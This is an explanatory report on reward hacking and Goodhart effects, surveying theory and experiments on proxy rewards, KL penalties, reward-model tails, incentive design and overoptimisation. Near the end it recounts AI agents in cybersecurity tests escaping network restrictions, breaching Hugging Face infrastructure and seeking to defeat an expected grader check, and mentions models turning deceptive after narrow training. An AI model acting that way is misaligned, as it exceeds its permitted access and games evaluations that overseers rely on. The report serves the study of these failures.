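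El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective a designer can safely be when the goal is bounded and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, the designer should keep at least about the top 49 per cent of items. At 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and error are both normally distributed, the rough limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one item in 50 billion. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to keep only the very top items.

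The tail of the goal's distribution matters too. If outstanding items are more common than very large errors, a very high score probably belongs to an outstanding item. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, where goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and goal among top items approaches 1 when the error has the thinner tail.

If a proxy's error is independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a better item always has at least as good a chance of passing any cut-off. A heavy-tailed error can erase everything that moderate selection gained, but the average result can be worse than random only if the error depends on the goal.

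### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes mainly by where the expected goal ends up.

| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy fades | Normal goal and normal error, with the goal varying more |
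| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed independent error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. A bounded goal that rises and then falls back to its average counts as strong in the 2024 paper, because selection past the peak does harm, but as weak under the 2025 definitions, because the goal never approaches its minimum.

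For jointly normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence changes the size of the gain but not its direction, provided the goal varies more than the error. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance, then for a high cut-off $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the fraction is one half whatever the covariance. It is negative only if $a+c$ is negative, which means that the proxy was already negatively correlated with the goal before anyone selected on it. A designer would see that in ordinary data. Normal variables are reassuring mainly because the relationship between proxy and goal is the same at high proxy values as at average ones.

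Ordinary data may not reveal other kinds of dependence. Suppose the error is normally distributed but varies more for some goal values than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that extreme selection then picks items with the goal value that has the most variable errors. If those are the worst items, selection does worse than picking at random, even though the errors at each goal value have no heavy tail. In one of the simulated cases that failed, the proxy still ranked pairs of items correctly 83 per cent of the time.

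El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example. The error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so a designer who checked those two statistics would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse items, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens. The example is artificial, and it shows only that checking averages and variances cannot rule out such a collapse.

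### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail completely. If the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

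Their construction raises the total probability of all outputs with a reward above some high level $t$ to $c/t$. Suppose that the chance of such an output under the starting policy is $1/t^3$, and let $c$ be 10. At $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy produces one 1 per cent of the time. Its average reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. At $t = 100{,}000$, it produces one 0.01 per cent of the time. The average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024. If the reward followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112.

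Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal itself has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same expected goal value. A policy can therefore earn a very high reward with almost no improvement on the goal. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the model is no worse than before training.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which could leave room for real improvement. They also prove that if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it could also remove the incentive to care about rare, very large gains or losses, as in stock trading.

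### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts each roughly followed a bell curve. The shape of Starling's score distribution for random tokens was ambiguous.

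Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the catastrophic case requires a large gain in reward from a small divergence. A more powerful search might still find a worse case.

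*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar shape. When the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored sampled attempts at a competition mathematics problem, the upper tail of the scores was close to a truncated bell curve.

Light-tailed scores are reassuring only if the errors are also independent of the goal, and the errors probably aren't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that performance on the goal declined under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence explains the discrepancy. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) examined six highly ranked reward models on mathematics and programming problems and found a plausible source of this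 dependence. Correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If an engineer draws enough answers, an incorrect one can therefore outscore every correct one.

How often this does damage depends on the task. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five kinds of task using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the engineer keeps the one with the highest reward. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all on the same set of programming problems. In the worst case, choosing the program that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 was 17 percentage points less likely to give a correct program than choosing one at random.

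In the same study, the spread of the top scores predicted trouble worse than chance. The average correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it very well, as did how accurately the reward model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. A light tail in the scores is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody also checks the answers that produced them.

### Proxies that can never mislead

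The tail results concern averages under heavy selection. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi)$$

where $J_P$ and $J_G$ are the expected rewards under the proxy and the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no improvement in the proxy can ever make the goal worse.

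They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room, but becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. Their proxy scores are 1 and 0.9, but they are worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner.

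Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the goal, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value.

The proof is easiest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Rescale the rewards so that these two policies score 1 and 0. An agent that follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise the worst, scores $\lambda$ on both. Now suppose a third policy scores 0.7 on the proxy and 0.5 on the goal. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the coin-tossing agent scores lower than the third policy on the proxy but higher on the goal, so the proxy is hackable, contradicting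 the assumption. Any difference between a policy's two scores leads to the same contradiction, so each policy's two scores must be equal, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

For agents whose choice depends only on the current situation, the proof instead uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, and the policy can change freely in small steps, some small step will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small steps in every direction are still possible within those sets.

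The exceptions are restricted sets of policies. If an agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, such as all the policies without randomness in a finite environment, unhackable proxies that differ from the goal usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, not all lie on one straight line. Some infinite sets also allow unhackable proxies, if their policies can't vary freely in every direction.

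A proxy can be hackable and still serve its purpose. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition doesn't depend on how much harm a reversal does or whether training would ever reach it. It even covers cases where a policy with a low proxy reward would serve the goal very well, though optimisation is unlikely to find that policy.

### How much a designer would have to specify

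In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe under full optimisation. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance and rewards only outcomes. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts without any information will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels. They prove that to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

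$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big)$$

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The value of $q$ is what the designer could expect from an agent with the best arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. The KL term compares two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$.

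The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each safe outcome is attainable one time in a million, the designer needs to list about a million of them to have a good chance that at least one is attainable.

Suppose that $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million. The KL term is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's judgement of which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is a future history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of these histories. These numbers are not part of the theorem, so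 how alarming it is depends on how rare and how unpredictable safe outcomes are.

They also prove that limited capability can make a poor proxy useful, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their less capable agent incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the best policies available without information. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than those policies, provided that some of them sometimes turn out better than others. Under slight pressure the agent only shifts slightly towards the better ones, and a crude proxy can be good enough for that. The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or to check whether an existing proxy is suitable.

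The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. An extension allows outcomes within a group to share a value, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences have much more structure than that. The model also excludes designers who correct the proxy while watching the agent, and rewards that judge actions directly.

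Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, which is true if an agent fully optimises that objective. But developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer learns, and the researchers leave the safety of such models to future work.

### Is divergence unavoidable?

Some researchers hold that any proxy will diverge from its goal under enough optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* bases this claim on the misspecification and estimation errors that separate a trained system from what people want. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

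On the other view, divergence depends on conditions that a designer can examine and sometimes change. The positive theorems for light-tailed, independent errors support this, as do the 59 combinations in which the highest-scoring answers were better than average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training. It describes the classic harmful error as one that gives a bad output a higher reward than the best output. A smaller error that gives a bad output a middling reward won't make that output the optimum, but it can slow training by holding the policy near that output for a while.

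These views conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different premises about how far optimisation goes, what counts as failure, and whether anyone can revise the proxy after seeing what it produces. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes optimisation continues to the limit, whereas an engineer who keeps the best of 32 answers stops very early. A reward model with one disastrous flaw in every billion outputs will fail in the limit but could work well for that engineer. Skalse and colleagues count a single reversed pair of policies as failure, while the tail results concern whether the expected value of the goal goes up or down.

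The conditional view is more useful to an AI developer, who can measure the goal at each level of optimisation pressure and stop optimising. The operator of a token network can't stop the miners, and would do better to plan as if they will eventually find every profitable way to exploit the proxy.

### What a designer can estimate

The most useful measurement is the average goal value among the highest-scoring items, compared with the average overall. If experts check 200 answers from the top eighth of scores and 200 chosen at random, and about half are correct, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. These samples are large enough to detect failures as large as the worst one in the programming tasks, but not a mild decline.

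If the designer can identify bad items, their scores can also show how heavy the error's tail is. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of bad items that score above each value. The curve falls more and more steeply if the error is normal, falls in a straight line if it is exponential, and flattens out if it is heavy-tailed. This test assumes that the error is independent of the goal, so the designer should also compare how widely scores vary among good items and among bad ones.

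For answers that are either correct or incorrect, Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly how many samples it takes before the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one. If both groups' scores are normal, and incorrect answers have the lower average but the larger standard deviation,

$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2$$

where $n^*$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the difference between the two groups' means and $s$ is the difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4. Then $n^*$ is about 23. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, $n^*$ is about 3,000. A modest error in measuring the spread therefore changes the answer enormously, and the formula is better for recognising a risk than for setting an exact limit.

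Inspecting a sample of outputs cannot rule out failures under much stronger selection than the sample contains. An engineer who inspects 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no exploit can be 95 per cent confident that exploits make up less than 0.1 per cent of outputs. Suppose that exploits make up just under that share and always receive the highest scores. Best-of-10 sampling would select one about 1 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent of the time. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one heavy-tailed error looked harmless up to 512 samples, although the theory guarantees an eventual decline.

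Assuming that the curve turns only once is also risky. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Gui and colleagues give a weaker result for best-of-N sampling, that the true reward can change direction no more often than average quality does as one moves up the ranking by score. A designer can therefore be certain that the first turn is the last only if average quality changes direction at most once, which they would have to check with labelled items across the whole ranking.

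Paying miners gives them a reason to produce larger errors, so a token network needs to take new samples after payments begin, including items from the participants who earn the most.

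## Choosing what to measure and how strongly to reward it

Before training or payment begins, a designer has to decide what to measure, how many things to measure, how strongly to reward each, and whether to publish the formula. Of these questions, economists have studied reward strength the longest, because they wanted to know why so many employees receive a fixed wage when employers could pay them for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proposed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that fixed wages are common because most jobs include several tasks, and paying for the ones that are easy to measure draws effort away from the others.

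### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose a worker spends $t_1$ hours on one task and $t_2$ on another, ten hours in total, and the result is worth $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$. An even split is worth 5. A worker on a fixed salary who finds both tasks equally tiring has no reason to refuse if the employer asks for an even split. Now suppose the employer can measure only $t_1$ and adds a bonus of one cent for each hour spent on the first task. The worker now loses a cent for every hour spent on the second task, so all ten hours go to the first and the value falls to 0, just as it would with a bonus of 100 dollars an hour.

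Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus paid at a constant rate in cases like this, where the unmeasured task is essential and the worker cares only about total effort. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. It requires that people do some work without a bonus, since otherwise a fixed wage would produce nothing, but that is plausible for a salaried employee.

The value falls to zero because the worker considers only the bonus. Suppose instead that the worker dislikes lopsided days, so each dollar of hourly bonus moves only one hour. At one dollar, the split is 6 and 4, and the value falls only to 4.9. At four dollars, the value falls to 3, and at five dollars, it falls to 0. A bonus can also be worthwhile if it brings in extra work, since twelve hours split 8 and 4 are worth 5.7.

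For tasks that compete only partly, the best reward can lie anywhere between these cases. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward per unit of measured effort, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $d$ is the unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. If both values are 1 and $d$ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If unmeasured effort is worth 3, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If the tasks help each other, $d$ is negative and the reward should be higher than $B_1$.

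Noise and gaming are further reasons to pay less. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for unpredictable pay, so the best reward falls as the measure gets noisier. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a measure the worker can manipulate can lead to exactly the same formula. For example, suppose real work is worth 1 per unit, the cost of work and the cost of faking it both rise with the square of the amount, and faking costs $k$ times as much as the same amount of work. The best reward is then $k/(1+k)$, which is a half if faking costs as much as working and a fifth if it costs a quarter as much. Even with a reward of a fifth, four fifths of the measured output would be fake, because a weaker reward reduces the waste but not the fake share.

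### Where weak rewards are possible

Some evidence suggests that employers follow this logic. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies showing that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically received no bonus. According to the theory, franchisees can safely have strong incentives because they own the long-term value of the store and lose money if they neglect it. A miner in a token network owns machines but only a tiny share of the network's reputation, so the miner is more like a store manager on commission than a franchisee.

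A language model that has learned from human writing can already do some useful work before anyone rewards it. A developer can therefore keep the reward weak and hope that a quality nobody can measure well, such as tact, survives the training. An untrained game-playing agent has no such qualities to preserve. The strength of a reward matters only relative to the other terms in the training objective. If reward is the only term, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. If there is also a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty.

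Token networks can rarely use a fixed wage, because one person could collect it many times through Sybil accounts. They also don't fully control how strong their rewards are, because they set payments in tokens and the market sets the price. *DAOs, Tokens, and Goodhart's Forest* (spengrah, 2020) describes how a new exchange, Sushiswap, rewarded people for depositing certain tokens, including UMA. UMA's price rose from around 6 dollars to as much as 27, which raised the returns on UMA's own incentive programme and drew more activity to it. These increases did not reflect UMA's success at its own goals.

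Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion, which suits networks better, is to put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak ones. A network could pay anonymous miners by formula for storing data, and pay a few identified people a salary to write software and answer complaints.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI agent whose proxy covers only some of the attributes its designer values. The designer wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent maximises the proxy.

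Their example is a recommender system that chooses which posts users see. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. The table uses made-up starting levels and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

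| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first, but optimising it eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the last. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough for the harm to outweigh any gains elsewhere. If both conditions hold, a different optimisation algorithm won't help.

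The floor at zero limits the damage in the table. A designer can therefore protect something they can't measure by limiting how far it can fall. For example, a company might have no good measure of how carefully a coding agent treats customer records, but it can deny the agent permission to delete them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy takes this further by holding every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in value. This is hard to do if the omitted attributes are numerous or unknown. Their second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The designer looks at the current state, rewards the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource, lets the agent work for a short time, then chooses again. At the start of the example, a small amount of the resource adds seven times as much revenue as diversity, so rewarding revenue makes sense. When all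 four attributes reach 5, no trade between them is worthwhile and the designer should switch the agent off.

This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and accepts each new proxy or an order to stop. The agent must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up diversity only to gain revenue or engagement. If it isn't efficient, the designer can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

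Updating is harder when people are the optimisers. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a maxim from Soviet planning that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125, because a very good year leads to a higher target. Miners also buy equipment based on the current formula, so a network that changes the formula often may have to pay them more to take that risk. Miners who hold tokens may be able to vote the change down.

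### One measure or several

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a slate of measures, because gaming several at once is harder than gaming one. The law firm Clifford Chance used to base bonuses on billable hours alone, then switched to seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The telecommunications company SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons. Neither example shows how much gaming the slate prevented.

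Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining a slate of measures into a single score. A manager can follow that advice, but a training algorithm or payment formula usually needs one number, so it matters how the measures are combined. Suppose the employer in the ten-hour example learns to measure both tasks and pays $1.10 an hour for one and $1 for the other. The worker spends all ten hours on the better-paid task, and the value is still 0. If the employer instead pays according to whichever task received fewer hours, the worker splits the hours evenly and the value is 5.

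Paying by the lowest score means that one bad measurement can ruin an honest participant's result. If a miner must pass seven independent tests, and each wrongly fails an honest miner 5 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of honest miners will fail at least one.

Averaging reduces noise, but less than you might expect if the measures share a flaw. The error variance of an average of $n$ equally noisy measures is

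$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of each measure and $c$ is the correlation between any two errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four measures cut the variance only to 0.625 of its original size, compared with a quarter for independent ones, and no number of them can cut it below a half. Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons may therefore add little to each other.

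### Secret and rotating measures

Hiding the reward formula makes gaming harder for people, who have to work out what the operator is paying for, but makes little difference to a policy in training. The agent trained on CoastRunners found its lagoon by trial and error, without access to the scoring rules. People can experiment too. For example, a miner with twenty accounts can run each one slightly differently and compare the payments. Secrecy also harms honest participants, who can't tell which part of their service to improve, predict their income or check that the operator isn't favouring friends.

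Public networks can seldom keep a reward formula secret, because anyone can run one of the computers that keep the ledger and read the formula there. Even if part of the calculation happens elsewhere, the ledger usually records who received what, so outsiders can estimate the formula from past payments.

It is easier to publish the formula and hide which work it will apply to. A storage network could announce that it tests one file in a hundred, then draw the files at random after miners have agreed to store them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that rare random audits can deter misconduct by AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agents cannot learn the draws in advance. Some networks also temporarily hide validators' scores.

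Rotating measures work in a similar way. Suppose the employer can measure either task, but only one a week, and tosses a coin to choose which after the work is finished. A worker who spends all ten hours on one task earns either ten hours' bonus or nothing, while an even split guarantees five hours' bonus. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk even slightly will prefer to split the time. If the employer announces the choice before the work starts, the worker spends all ten hours on that task and the value is 0.

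Training usually maximises average reward, regardless of how much the reward varies, so rotating measures at random is equivalent to rewarding their average. Rotation avoids running every measure on every answer, but it adds no pressure to score evenly across them. The developer would gain more by keeping one measure out of training and using it to check the result, although this check gradually becomes less useful if the developer keeps using it to choose between training runs.

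### Rewarding outcomes or steps

Outcome measures reward the finished result and are usually closer to the goal, but successes may be too rare to learn from. Suppose a task has four steps and an untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of completing each one. It will finish about one attempt in 10,000, so 1,000 attempts will probably produce no reward. A process measure, which rewards each step, would reward about one attempt in ten. When people are paid for outcomes, their pay also depends on luck, which is a reason to base less of it on outcomes.

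With a process measure, an agent may keep collecting the reward for an intermediate step and never go on to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate stage or move on to the goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and is followed by 1,000 moments that earn nothing. Going for the goal then earns about 0.1 points per moment on average. If the designer adds 5 points for each moment at the intermediate stage, staying there earns about fifty times as much. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because an agent gains no extra reward by staying in place.

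Outcome measures have the opposite weakness, since they don't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of getting the result. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to exploit particular software flaws and submit the answer strings they found. Gans and Holden describe how the agents escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but they kept attacking because a published description of the test led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended flaw, and they looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. A process check might have caught the unauthorised routes, but only if the agents could not falsify the evidence it relied on.

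### Narrower tasks and simpler measures

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, calls the Hugging Face breach a symptom of "distorted intelligence". He argues that laboratories train models to score well on imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmarks. They adjust the same large model for each new task instead of building separate models for coding or legal work. Acemoglu suspects that every round of adjustment fits the model too closely to its measure and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he accepts that such models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. The article's summary recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains.

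One experiment gives his suspicion some support. Schneier, in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, quotes researchers who trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on unrelated prompts. But when the researchers changed the training data so that the user wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Perhaps the strongest reply from developers of general models is that the damage depended on the purpose the examples conveyed, and that better training could prevent it without confining the model to one domain.

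The most direct published reply comes from another economist, not a laboratory. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) objects that confining AI to safe domains would discourage experimentation and leave what remained to a few organisations. He thinks most present uses of AI would never have appeared under that policy, and that people can learn to manage AI's distortions after the fact, as they have with one another's. His argument is about the drawbacks of confinement and leaves open whether it would reduce reward hacking. Managing problems afterwards also works better for mistakes that people can notice and reverse than for an intrusion into another company's systems.

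A narrow task with a simple measure can still go badly wrong, as it did in CoastRunners, a single game with a single score. Simplifying a measure usually means omitting more of the goal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict losses when a measure omits parts of the goal. Confinement is the more promising half of Acemoglu's proposal, because an agent that can't reach other systems can't damage them, whatever its reward omits. Confinement also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate jobs by how easily an employer can measure them.

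### A checklist for a proposed reward

A reviewer can work through these questions with nothing more than the proposed formula and rough estimates of cost.

1. What useful work does the formula ignore, and does it compete with the paid work for the same time, money or computing power? If it does, ask for a lower reward, a separate job or a new measure.
2. How far could each ignored attribute fall? If the answer is "all the way", ask what permission or hard limit would stop it.
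3. What does it cost to raise the measure by one unit honestly, and by the cheapest trick? Be especially wary of a high reward if the trick is cheaper.
4. What happens if the token's price quadruples, or if a developer halves the KL penalty?
5. Can a participant score well while neglecting one measure entirely? Set each measure to zero in turn and recalculate the payment.
6. How many honest participants would fail by accident? Multiply the pass rates if the tests are independent.
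7. What would a participant do after reading the whole formula and every past payment?
8. Could an agent earn more per hour by repeating an intermediate step than by finishing?
9. Who can change the formula or stop the payments, how quickly, and who would profit from blocking them?

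## Deciding when to stop training against a learned reward

Training changes the answers that a reward model has to judge, so a reward model that predicts human preferences well at the start may predict them badly later. Researchers call training past the point where performance on the intended goal peaks *overoptimisation*. A developer can limit the damage by stopping near that point, but can't find it by watching the reward, which usually keeps rising after that.

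### The 2022 experiment

Measuring overoptimisation directly would mean paying people to rate answers at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

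With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

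One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small proxy model chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently had its own faults, which the experiment couldn't measure.

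Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down, with different values for each method. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to extremal failure, and found that the bend weakened as the proxy models grew. They chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

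### Where the curves peak

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so each value of $d$ corresponds to a number of samples $n$. If, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, where the divergence is 6.25. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples.

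| Samples | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

A developer who stopped at 100 samples would get 94 per cent of the best possible gain with a fourteenth of the computing. Going far past the peak also does little harm here, because the gain wouldn't disappear until $d$ reached 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

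For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

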